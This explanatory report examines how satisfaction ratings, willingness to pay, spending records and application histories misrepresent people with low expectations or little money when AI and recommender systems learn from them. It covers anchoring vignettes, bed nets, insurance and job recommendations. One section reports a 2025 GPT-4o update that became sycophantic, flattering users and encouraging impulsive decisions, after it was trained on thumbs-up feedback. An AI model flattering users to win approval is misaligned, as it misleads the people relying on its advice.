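In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Richard Oliver proposes that satisfaction depends on a customer's expectation and on the gap between that expectation and what she got. Marketing researchers call this idea expectancy disconfirmation. In Oliver's model, satisfaction then influences her attitude and intention to buy. He tested the model in a two-stage field study of flu inoculation, and the results supported it both for people who were inoculated and for people who weren't.

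A simple formula for a scale from 1 to 5 keeps only the gap:

$$\text{rating} = 3 + \text{quality} - \text{expectation}$$

An expectation-anchored rating measures how a service compares with what the rater expected. Suppose a village clinic has a quality of 2 and its patients expect 1, so they rate it 4. A clinic in town has a quality of 4, but its patients expect 4, so they rate it 3. A system trained on these ratings wrongly learns that the village clinic is better. If its job is to spread good practice, it will copy the village clinic, and if its job is to send help to low scorers, it will send help to the town clinic.

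Ratings also change as people get used to a service. If the villagers come to expect the quality they get, which is 2, their rating falls to 3 even though the clinic hasn't changed. Once all patients know what to expect, every clinic scores 3.

The formula may exaggerate the problem, because in Oliver's model expectation also affects satisfaction directly. If each point of expectation adds half a point to the rating, perhaps because hopeful patients see what they hope to see, the village clinic scores 4.5 and the town clinic 5, which is the right order. The order is wrong only if each point adds less than a third of a point. *Expectation confirmation theory*, a wiki entry on TheorizeIt, reports another objection. People who expect bad service and get it are unlikely to be satisfied, yet the formula predicts a rating of 3. Researchers have therefore proposed that people might judge service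 by other standards, such as what they want or what they think is fair. A villager who compared her clinic with the care she wanted would not inflate its score, so a designer has to measure how much low expectations raise ratings.

### Rating the same described service

Survey researchers had found the same problem in questions about health and politics. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) quote Sen's observation that people in Kerala live longest of all Indians but report by far the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical facilities poor, report the least. Their remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person's situation that respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Everyone rates the same description, so differences in the ratings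 reveal differences in people's standards.

In the invented case, patients of both clinics also rate a described service of quality 2:

| | Village clinic | Town clinic |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2 | 4 |
| What its patients expect | 1 | 4 |
| Their rating of the clinic | 4 | 3 |
| Their rating of the described service | 4 | 1 |
| Clinic's rating minus the described service's | 0 | 2 |
| Corrected quality | 2 | 4 |

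The two groups' ratings of the described service differ by 3 points, which equals the gap in their expectations. Each patient applies the same expectation to the clinic and to the described service, so subtracting one rating from the other removes its effect.

Real answer categories are not evenly spaced, so King and colleagues do not subtract one rating from another. The simple version of their method records where a person's own rating falls among her ratings of the vignettes: below the worst one, equal to it, between it and the next, and so on. In a second version, a statistical model estimates how the cut-offs between categories shift with traits such as age, education and country. Researchers can then show vignettes to only a sample of respondents, which would suit a platform that can't ask every user to read several paragraphs.

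King and colleagues tried the method on a question about how much say people have in getting their government to address issues that interest them. The 430 respondents in two Chinese provinces reported more say than the 551 in three Mexican ones, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a vignette character who can't vote and "suffers in silence".

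Eyesight can be measured objectively, unlike how much say people have in politics. Chinese and Slovak respondents rated their own eyesight similarly, but an eye chart test showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. After the vignette correction, the ratings agreed with the test.

The vignettes have to describe a service close in quality to the one people are rating. If a vignette described a service of quality 1, the formula would give a rating of 0 for the town's patients, but the lowest they could tick is 1. The correction would then put the town clinic at 3 instead of 4, still ahead of the village clinic.

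### When the correction fails

The method assumes that everybody reads a vignette as describing the same level of quality, an assumption King and colleagues call vignette equivalence. While testing questions about health, they considered a vignette about somebody who can run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and would have rated the runner as less healthy than somebody who could manage only 5 km.

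The method also assumes response consistency, meaning that a person uses the scale the same way for herself and for the vignette. Deprivation could easily break this assumption. Suppose the village woman expects 1 for herself, because she believes that better care is not for people like her, but expects 4 for the stranger in the vignette. She rates the vignette 1 and her own clinic 4. The correction then puts her clinic at 5, still ahead of the town's 4, so the ranking looks corrected but is as wrong as before.

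Neither assumption has done well in tests. If people all read two vignettes the same way, the distance they perceive between them should not vary with age or schooling. Testing response consistency requires objective measures, which give a separate estimate of where each person puts the cut-offs. *Slipping Anchor?* (2011) rejects both assumptions for older English people's reports of their physical and cognitive functioning, though it also describes a weaker test that does not reject response consistency.

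Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, tested reports of mobility and cognition by people aged 50 and over at sites in eight African and Asian countries. Vignette equivalence and response consistency both failed when they compared countries. Within single countries, vignette equivalence held mostly at African sites and failed mostly at Asian ones. They concluded that vignettes could not correct the differences between countries. They had less evidence on response consistency, because only three sites had objective measures, and for only a few hundred people.

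Meeting one of these assumptions can also make it harder to meet the other. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that a detailed description helps people read it in the same way, but may also make the person described unlike the reader, who then judges that person by a different standard. All these tests concern health rather than services, so a designer who wants to correct clinic ratings would need to run similar tests on clinic patients.

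### How many people praise poor care

Vignettes can also measure how common low expectations are. In *Expectations of healthcare quality*, Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues (2019) surveyed internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They invited people to take part if they had typed in a web address that did not exist or had expired. Of the 57,786 people who agreed, 17,996 completed the questions used in the analysis.

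All of these people rated a clinic visit in which a courteous nurse changes a patient's blood pressure medicine without checking his blood pressure or asking about his symptoms. On a scale of poor, fair, good, very good and excellent, 53% rated the visit good or better. Some respondents also rated a visit in which nobody examines an injured arm, or a visit with poor communication or disrespectful treatment. Between 54% and 57% rated these visits good or better.

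People with no formal schooling had 2.2 times the odds of giving the blood pressure visit a good rating, compared with university graduates. Those who said that health staff had discriminated against them or made them feel inferior had about 1.5 times the odds of giving a good rating, compared with those who reported neither. This is consistent with bad experiences lowering people's expectations.

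The 53% is hard to interpret, however, because somebody who clicked at random would choose one of the top three answers 60% of the time. Roder-DeWan and colleagues kept the survey short and shuffled the answers to discourage careless clicking. But to reduce the burden on respondents, they left out a vignette of good care, which would have shown whether people could tell good care from poor care. People who described their own health as excellent also had 5.2 times the odds of giving a good rating, compared with those in poor health. They may need less from clinics, as the researchers suggest, or they may tend to choose the top answer whatever the question.

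A later survey found that far fewer people praised poor care. *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 18,312 adults who had used health care in the past year, drawn from nationally representative samples and mostly interviewed by phone. Only 16.1% rated a poor visit fair or better. About 8% rated it good or better, which is the figure to compare with the earlier survey's 53%.

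Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their vignette design, their representative samples and their inclusion of people with less education and income. Including these people should have had the opposite effect, because people with less education were more likely to praise poor care in both surveys. The wording of the vignettes and the way people took the survey are better explanations, and 53% is probably too high an estimate of how many people accept poor care.

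The better survey still found a link with deprivation, but it was modest. People with post-secondary education had 0.66 times the odds of accepting the poor visit that people with no schooling had. If 20% of the unschooled accepted it, about 14% of the most educated would. The richest third had 0.68 times the odds of the poorest third. Acceptance varied much more between countries, from 6% in the UK to 41% in South Korea, and had almost no correlation with health spending per person. A designer therefore can't guess people's expectations from how rich their country is.

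Hanandita and Tampubolon (2015), in *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, used a survey of 3,735 Indonesians aged 40 and over, a third of whom also rated vignettes describing health problems. People who had completed nine years of school judged the same problem more harshly than people who had not. Correcting for this difference widened the gap between the two groups in reporting very good cognition from 3 percentage points to 9, and the gap for breathing from 3 points to 6. The raw ratings had therefore hidden much of the inequality.

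An earlier study of Indonesia found the opposite bias. Hanandita and Tampubolon suggest that their simpler vignettes, newer data or narrower age range may explain the disagreement, but they can't say which. Since the studies disagree on even the direction of the bias, raising or lowering less educated people's ratings by a fixed amount would be a poor substitute for measuring their standards.

### Stars and thumbs as a training signal

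Some people rate more generously than others, so designers of recommender systems often subtract each person's average rating from her ratings. This does not help with the two clinics if each patient has rated only her own, because her rating is the same as her average and both clinics end up at 0. Ratings from a villager who had used both would put them in the right order, since she would give the town clinic 5 out of 5 and her own 4. A direct vote between the two would do the same. But the people who expect least have often only ever had one clinic to go to.

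Thumbs-up ratings carry less information than star ratings. Suppose the woman gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs up whenever it is better than she expected. If she expects a quality of 1, she gives a thumbs up to replies of quality 2 and quality 4 alike, so her ratings give the developer no reason to improve on 2. If the developer saves money by sending each user to the cheapest model that still gets a thumbs up, the woman will get the worst one. She then never sees a better reply, so her expectation doesn't rise.

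Ratings from people who expect plenty can also mislead a developer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that the company released in late April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

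Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The account is an early assessment of several changes at once, so it does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It is also about agreeable replies rather than low expectations, and OpenAI did not break down the feedback by users' circumstances. It is still relevant to the clinics because the people giving feedback approved, and only people who compared the model with a standard of their own noticed the problem.

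In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may reduce flattery if people tire of it. It would not help people who expect little, because they can stay satisfied as long as they see nothing better.

Chatbots that advise farmers or patients, or that work in languages with little training data, are likely to meet many users who expect little. A field trial can check these users' ratings by asking agronomists, doctors or fluent speakers to grade the same replies, but it has to cover more than one group. Suppose villagers who expect a quality of 1 rate replies of quality 1, 2 and 3, and townspeople who expect 4 rate replies of quality 3, 4 and 5. The villagers give ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and the townspeople give 2, 3 and 4. Within each group, the ratings correlate perfectly with the experts' grades.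 Across all six replies, the correlation is only 0.13, and the group with the worse replies gives the higher average rating. A trial in the village alone would wrongly suggest that ratings can be used to compare villages with towns.

### What a builder can do with the score

A builder who keeps the ratings can add vignettes. King and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first two or three vignettes if these were close to the levels people were rating. They recommend asking people about themselves first, then showing the vignettes in random order, with characters whose names suit each respondent's culture and sex. For users who read little, pictures may work better than text. Hu, Lee and colleagues developed picture vignettes because written ones take time and effort, as described in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022).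 Before relying on a correction, the builder should check it against an objective measure for at least some users, as King and colleagues did with the eye chart.

Some objective measures can replace the ratings. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, calls them external anchors and gives medical tests and public records as examples. For health care, researchers can send standardised patients, people trained to present the same symptoms at every clinic. Roder-DeWan and colleagues cite a study in India that used them and found that only 21% of providers managed tuberculosis correctly. For advice about pay, the builder can check whether people who followed it got a raise.

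Expert checks cover only what the experts look for. Lewis and colleagues also gave people a description of a visit that met clinical standards, and 64% rated the visit below very good. The researchers think some respondents may have marked it down because the description mentioned no courtesy and the visit ended without a prescription. Patients are wrong to insist on a prescription they don't need, but they know better than any doctor whether the staff treated them with respect. A builder could have experts judge the medical care and ask patients how respectfully they were treated, using a vignette to correct the patients' scores.

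Tracking one person's ratings over time avoids comparing people with different standards, but that person's standards can change too. If the village clinic improves from 2 to 3, its rating rises from 4 to 5. But if the clinic advertises the improvement and the villagers come to expect 3, the rating falls from 4 to 3, much as discontent rose in Andhra Pradesh after the government's programme. Asking the villagers to rate the described service again would reveal the change, since its rating would drop from 4 to 2, leaving the clinic 1 point above it instead of level. However, *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes an attempt to track changes in patients' standards this way that had enough problems to make the researchers doubt the method's reliability there.

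If none of these checks is possible, the builder should not use the average score to rank services or train a model. Low ratings can still warn of bad service. The village woman could give a bad clinic a 4, but a 2 from her would mean that the clinic had fallen below even her expectation of 1. The absence of low ratings doesn't show that a service is good, because people who are resigned to bad service may not complain. If the builder drops only the ratings of people who seem to expect little, the system will learn from the town's patients alone, so any replacement for the score must also cover the village.

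## Allocating by demand when people differ in ability to pay

Ratings from people with different expectations have no common scale, so a designer who has to compare a village with a town may turn to money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for something. An advantage over star ratings is that the person has to part with something real. Auctions use willingness to pay directly, and a shop that ranks products by expected revenue uses it indirectly. But a dollar is harder to give up for someone who has few of them, so an offer reflects both how much the thing matters to a person and how much money they have.

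Consider two invented households that want the last place on a training course. Household A has an income of 10,000 a year and household B has 100,000. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. On that scale the course would add 0.01 to A's well-being and 0.002 to B's. A household with income $m$ and gain $g$ will pay up to the amount $w$ that leaves it no worse off:

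$$\ln(m - w) + g = \ln m \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = m(1 - e^{-g}) \approx mg$$

A would gain five times as much from the place as B, but B has ten times A's income. A offers about 100 and B about 200, so a system that gives the place to the highest bidder gives it to B. With this income gap, B wins whenever B's gain is more than about a tenth of A's.

Dividing each offer by the household's income recovers the gains of 0.01 and 0.002 and puts A first. The inverse of income serves here as a distributional weight, which sets how much a dollar counts depending on whose it is. A more general weight is $m^{-\theta}$, where $m$ is income and $\theta$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At $\theta = 0$ every dollar counts the same, and at $\theta = 1$ the weight is the inverse of income. With these two offers, A comes first for any $\theta$ above about 0.3.

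A preference learner can mistake ability to pay for stronger preference even without an auction. If a shop fits a logit model to its sales with one price coefficient for all customers, it assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, so it attributes richer customers' larger offers to stronger taste. More sales data won't correct this, because an offer of 100 is equally consistent with a large gain to a poor household and a small gain to a rich one. The designer needs to know something about incomes.

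### What prices are good for

Prices carry information that no planner has. Among people with similar means, willingness to pay is a decent measure of how much something matters to them. Suppose household C has the same income as A but would gain only 0.001 from the course. C offers 10, A outbids it, and nobody has to investigate which of them wants the course more. A lottery between the two would pick C half the time.

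Selling to the highest bidder can even be the best outcome for A, if A gets the money. If B takes the place and pays A 150, the payment adds 0.015 to A's well-being, more than the course would have, and B still gains 0.0005 overall. The table extends this example to two places on the course and four households, two like A and two like B.

| Rule | Gain to each A | Gain to each B | Total for the four |
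|---|---|---|---|
| Sell both places at 150; the seller keeps the money | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Free lottery | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Sell both places at 150; share the money equally among the four | 0.0075 | 0.0012 | 0.017 |

Selling and sharing beats the lottery even though the organiser doesn't know who is poor. It is hard to arrange in practice because strangers with no interest in the course would turn up for their share of the money. The AI systems this report covers rarely attempt it. The first row includes a shop that promotes whatever it expects to earn most from and a job platform that gives its best placements to employers and applicants who pay.

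### Bed nets, springs and insurance

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing*, tested the argument that charging for a product directs it to the people who will use it. They studied insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. Someone who gets a free net might fish with it or leave it in its bag, whereas a buyer presumably means to hang it up. Paying might also make people feel they ought to use the net, or convince them that it is a good one. Cohen and Dupas randomly assigned 16 prenatal clinics in western Kenya to give nets away or sell them at one of three prices, all at least 90% below cost.

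| Price of a net | Clinics | Pregnant women who took one |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 99% |
| $0.15 | 5 | 92% |
| $0.30 | 3 | 82% |
| $0.60 | 3 | 41% |

Three to ten weeks later, the researchers visited 226 of the women at home. Women who had paid were not clearly more likely to be using their nets than women who had got them free. To test whether payment itself changes behaviour, Cohen and Dupas had surprised some buyers at the counter with a lottery that cut the price, sometimes to zero. The discount made no significant difference to use. Charging also did not direct nets to the women most in need. Those who paid were no more anaemic (a common sign of malaria in pregnancy) than the ordinary patients at four clinics outside the scheme.

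Low demand at $0.60 therefore showed that most of these women would not or could not pay that much, but it was not evidence that they would have wasted a free net or were safer from malaria. Because demand fell steeply as the price rose, even though people in the region knew the nets well and stood to benefit a lot from them, Cohen and Dupas suspect that the women were short of cash or credit. The estimates of use are imprecise because so few women bought nets at the higher prices. Demand also leaves out the benefit to neighbours, which buyers have no reason to pay for. In an earlier Kenyan trial that the paper cites, households within 300 metres of villages with nets benefited as much as the villages themselves. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, this study and similar ones helped shift policy towards lower fees for preventive health products.

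Households can also show demand through the time they spend. In *Spring Cleaning* (2011), Kremer, Leino and colleagues studied a charity's project to protect springs in western Kenya by encasing the source in concrete so that clean water runs from a pipe. The charity protected the springs in random order. Protection reduced contamination at the source by 66% and diarrhoea among young children by about a quarter. Most households could choose between several water sources, so the researchers could estimate how much further people would walk for a protected one. On average, households valued a year of protection at 32.4 eight-hour days of walking.

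To convert days into dollars, the researchers asked 104 people how many extra minutes and how much money they would give for a protected spring. From the answers, they valued a day of time at about $0.09, or 7% of a casual farm labourer's daily wage. At that rate, a year of protection was worth $2.96 to a household. Under some stronger assumptions, households would pay at most $24 to save a year of healthy life, while health planners commonly consider anything under $100 or $150 good value.

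At $2.96 per household per year, protecting a typical spring with 31 user households yields about $950 in discounted benefits over 15 years but costs about $1,305, including maintenance. A planner who followed household demand would protect 29% of the springs, mostly those with many users, while one who valued a year of healthy life at $125 would protect 74%.

These parents' choices don't necessarily show that they care little about their children's health, because low income could also explain them. J-PAL's summary of the study says that people either don't understand the link between clean water and diarrhoea or value children's health less than experts usually assume, but the paper also considers income. In its economic model, the value of a year of life rises roughly with the square of consumption, so a household with a tenth of the means would pay about a hundredth as much for the same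 year. The model predicts that households in this part of Kenya would value a life at between $477 and $1,603, and the estimate from walking was $769.

The dollar figure also depends heavily on the dollar value placed on time. Thirty-two days is about an eighth of a working year, a lot of time to spend on cleaner water. If a day of walking is worth a quarter of the farm wage, households would pay $84 for a year of healthy life. At the full wage, they would pay about $330, well above the planners' thresholds. Kremer and colleagues think the full wage is too high, because farm work is seasonal and often far away. But a low dollar value of time partly reflects how few dollars households have.

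Parents may also misjudge the benefit. A typical child would go from five bouts of diarrhoea a year to four, which is hard to notice. Households with an extra year's experience of a protected spring valued it no more than other households did, though a year may be too short to learn its benefit.

The third case comes from a rich country. Massachusetts ran a subsidised insurance scheme for low-income adults, and the premium jumped by about $40 a month at certain income thresholds. People just above a threshold were nearly the same as those just below it, apart from the price they faced. *Subsidizing Health Insurance for Low-Income Adults* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Shepard, 2019) uses these jumps to estimate demand. At the first threshold, the premium rose from nothing to $39 a month and enrolment fell from 94% to 70%, according to the summary of the same title on Microeconomic Insights. At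 $116 a month, only 44% would enrol.

The people who dropped out were healthier than those who stayed, which explains some of the fall. But even they could expect medical costs three to four times what they would pay for insurance. Dropping out can still be rational because uninsured people on low incomes pay only 20% to 30% of their medical bills, and hospitals and doctors absorb the rest as charity or bad debt. Someone who expects $300 of care a month and would pay $75 of it herself saves only that $75 by insuring, plus whatever peace of mind is worth to her. An analyst who reads her refusal to insure as a choice of no care has assumed the wrong choice set, since her real alternative was care that others mostly paid for.

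Low demand here showed that insurance was worth little to these people on top of the care they could already get, but it is almost no evidence of how much they valued the care itself. Estimated unpaid care accounts for nearly the whole gap between cost and willingness to pay. That agreement in the totals doesn't prove that individuals offered less because they could get unpaid care, and tight budgets probably lowered their offers too.

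### Past spending as a stand-in for need

In those three cases an analyst could at least see the price, but many systems learn from total spending, with no record of what stopped people from spending more. American health systems use scores learned from spending to find patients with complex illnesses and enrol them in programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used commercial algorithm's scores, its inputs and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders seldom see together.

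The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

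At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients' 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more anaemia. Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so it would have passed a test of whether it hit its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

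The fault was in using cost as the target. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs understates how ill Black patients are. Every patient in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including transport problems, jobs and child care that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

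They then trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
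| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. None of the trained models came near 46.5%, so 26.7% is the better guide to what a developer could achieve by relabelling.

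Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it has a similar weakness. Patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count probably misses some illness among the people with the least access to care. The true gap may be larger than the recorded one. Using this label also assumes that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not test.

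The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used past data, and a better predictor was planned for a later version.

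Later work considers the predictors as well as the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the same case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a programme identifies. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke-risk model that gave weight to colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often. Such predictors can make a score depend on access to care again, even after the designer has corrected the label.

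Auditors following the checklist also ask whether the predicted outcome is a fair proxy for what patients need. This requires human judgement, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use for bias. To repeat the Obermeyer analysis today, a hospital would need a measure of health from outside the billing system, linked to the scores, as the researchers had.

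### Calls, trips and visits

Public services often allocate by demand without charging anything. A city may send repair crews where residents complain most, but residents differ in how readily they complain. Some may lack time, doubt that anyone will come, or worry about drawing attention to themselves.

Suppose two districts each have 100 broken street lights. Within a week, people report 80 of them in the first district and 20 in the second. The city counts only the reported lights, so it sends four crews to the first district for every one it sends to the second.

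Duplicate reports can reveal the difference. If reports of each light arrive at random and independently, a light with an 80% chance of at least one report gets 1.61 reports on average, and a light with a 20% chance gets 0.22. Among the lights that the city has heard about, the average is 2.0 reports in the first district and 1.1 in the second. The city can observe these averages, use them to work out the 80% and 20% chances, and estimate that each district has 100 broken lights. Researchers have used duplicates in this way to study New York's 311 line, which takes non-emergency complaints.

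The estimate fails if reports aren't independent. Neighbours may not call because they have seen that someone already did, or one resident may call five times. The estimate also can't detect a district that never calls. Sending inspectors to a random sample of streets would settle these doubts. This would cost money, but a city could do it every few years to check the formula.

Transport planners face a harder version of this problem, because their forecasts often start from surveys of the trips people already make. In the invented village, no woman commutes to town, so a model fitted to existing trips would forecast almost no passengers for a morning bus. Trying the bus out might not help either. As before, the clerical job is worth 3, piecework 1 and no paid work 0. Suppose the daily walk to town takes 5 off the value of the clerical job.

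| | The office keeps its rule | The office drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| No bus | 0% work as clerks | 3.5% |
| Free bus | 0% | 84% |

No one commutes on the bus when it is tried alone, and hardly anyone applies when the new hiring rule is tried alone. The bus company and the office would each have good data that seemed to show its change was pointless. When people face several limits at once, low demand after one is removed is weak evidence about the rest.

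Budgets based on past use don't account for demand beyond a service's capacity. If the village clinic has staff for 1,000 visits a year and the villagers need 3,000, it will record only 1,000, and a formula that pays per visit will fund 1,000 again. To show the unmet need, the clinic can easily record the people it turns away and how long the others wait, although this misses those who have stopped coming. When several clinics serve the same area, the methods economists use to estimate which options people had, such as those used for dialysis clinics, can also help.

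### The costs of correcting for means

Distributional weights are the most direct correction, but they need data that a designer may not have. Household income can be a poor guide to a person's means, because a woman in a comfortable household may control none of its money. Once people know that a low income raises the weight on their offers, some will understate their income. If B claims to earn 10,000, its offer of 200 beats A's 100 again.

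Somebody also has to choose $\theta$. At $\theta = 1$, A's weighted offer is five times B's. At $\theta = 2$, the value the Kenyan study's model uses, it is 50 times B's. Data on how people handle risk can suggest how fast money loses value to one person as she gets richer, but not how her gains should be weighed against someone else's. A designer who uses weights should therefore publish them and show how the ranking changes under other weights.

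Weighted offers may also be a clumsy way to help. If the organiser can pay A, the earlier table suggests selling the place to B and giving A the money. Weights make more sense when the organiser can't pay people, as a recommender usually can't, or when others also benefit from the product.

Another approach mixes prices with rationing. An organiser sells part of the stock at a price that only keen or well-off buyers will pay, then offers the rest cheaply or free through a lottery, a queue or an eligibility rule. The economists Piotr Dworczak, Scott Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour study when the benefits of departing from a single market price outweigh the drawbacks. Bed nets in Kenya were in effect sold this way, since shops charged the full price of several dollars while clinics offered subsidised nets to pregnant women.

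Rationing loses some of the information in prices. A lottery gives A and C the same chance, though A would gain ten times as much, and a queue favours people with time to wait. Rationing also tempts people to cheat. Of the 11 clinics that Cohen and Dupas asked to sell nets, four sold some to people who weren't eligible. The five clinics that gave nets away showed no sign of mismanagement.

Labels based on need avoid money, but they replace the person's own judgement with an expert's. In the health algorithm this was uncontroversial, because nobody thinks a patient's past bills express her wishes. It is harder to justify for the springs, because a planner who protects 74% of them spends money on some that their users value at less than the cost, and many of those households might rather have had the cash for food or school fees. Kremer and colleagues call this planner "paternalistic", though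 only for convenience. They give several reasons why the planner's higher valuation might still be right: parents may underestimate the benefit, children may count for too little in household decisions, and one family's clean water protects others from infection. Each of these reasons can be checked, so each is a better ground for overriding demand than the households' poverty alone.

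## Recommending jobs and courses where past applications follow gender and class

A system that recommends jobs learns from what people say they like, or from what they and others have applied for. Careers advisers relied on similar evidence long before computers were used for this. The system has no prices to learn from, because applicants do not usually bid for jobs.

In 1927 the American psychologist Edward K. Strong published the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, which asked men whether they liked or disliked various occupations, school subjects and pastimes. Strong compared the answers of men in one occupation, such as engineering, with those of men in general. A student who answered as the engineers did got a high score for engineering. In 1933 Strong published a separate form for women and scored it against the answers of employed women. Few women worked as engineers then, so the form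 was of little use to a girl who might have liked engineering.

In 1974 a combined form replaced the separate forms for men and women, which critics had objected to. Men and women still answered differently, so the publishers had to decide how to score them. Suppose men average 60 on a scale of mechanical interest and women 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group (invented numbers). A woman who scores 50 is average among all test-takers but above about 84% of women. A score based on everyone would steer her elsewhere, while a sex-normed score, which compares her only with women, would put mechanical work among her strong interests. Supporters of unadjusted scores, including the psychologist John Holland, argued that they better predicted which jobs people would choose. They may well have been right, since girls who had been kept away from tools did choose mechanical jobs less often,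 but giving a girl that prediction as advice gave her another reason not to choose one.

### What clicks, applications and hires record

Modern recommenders mostly use records of behaviour instead of questionnaires. *Job Recommender Systems* (de Ruijt and Bhulai, 2021) reviews 87 papers on such systems from the previous decade. A common method records which job adverts each person clicked on and recommends jobs that similar people clicked on. Researchers without click data sometimes use the jobs listed on people's CVs instead. Both clicks and past jobs depend on more than what the person wants.

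| Signal | What else it depends on | What it would show for the woman in the invented village |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Whether the site displayed the advert, and how high on the page | No interest in clerical work, because the site shows her sewing orders |
| Application | Her chance of success, and how badly she needs any job | No interest, because the office has turned down her neighbours |
| Hire | The employer's choice | A poor match, because the office hires nobody from the village |
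| Past jobs | All of the above, over many years | A seamstress |
| Enrolment in a course | Fees, entry grades, travel, and what her school taught | No interest in bookkeeping, because she could not afford the course |

Designers also need examples of jobs that a person did not want. De Ruijt and Bhulai found that some researchers use adverts the person saw and skipped, while others pick at random from jobs she never applied for. Random picking can record a job she has never heard of as one she rejected. An advert she opened but did not answer is better evidence, though she may have liked the job and doubted she would get it.

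*Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (Fawaz, 2019) describes LinkedIn's recommender, which predicted how likely a member was to apply for a job. It received feedback only on jobs it had displayed, and members clicked more on jobs near the top. Other LinkedIn engineers observed that users like applying for newly posted jobs. De Ruijt and Bhulai point out that the site may have created this preference by putting new adverts first, and that the most attractive older jobs may already have been filled.

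### Why people don't apply for jobs they want

Applying for a job takes effort, and rejection is unpleasant. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, build both costs into a model of job search. A job seeker comes across adverts one at a time and applies only if the job is worth at least

$$U^*(p) = b + \frac{c}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an application succeeds, and $c$ combines the cost of applying with the cost of being rejected. The base $b$ rises with the value of staying unemployed and continuing to look. (In the paper's notation, $b = rV_0 - \bar{R}$ and $c = \bar{k} + \bar{R}$, where $V_0$ is the value of unemployment, $r$ the rate at which people discount the future, $\bar{k}$ the cost of applying and $\bar{R}$ the cost of rejection.)

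Suppose $b$ is 0 and $c$ is 1. The threshold is then 2 for someone with a 50% chance of getting the job and 20 for someone with a 5% chance. If a woman from the town has a 50% chance, a woman from the village has a 5% chance, and both value the clerical job at 10, only the woman from the town will apply. A recommender trained on their applications would infer that only she likes office work.

Poor prospects also lower the base. Staying unemployed is worth less to someone with no savings or benefits, and less again if she rarely sees a vacancy. Suppose this lowers the village woman's base to −1.5. Her threshold for a job that she has a 50% chance of getting falls from 2 to 0.5, so she applies for a sewing contract worth 1, which a woman with a base of 0 would ignore. Her threshold for the clerical job falls only from 20 to 18.5, still far above the job's worth of 10. Deprivation has led her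 to apply for the worse job, but she still doesn't apply for the better one, so the recommender will score the worse one as the job she prefers.

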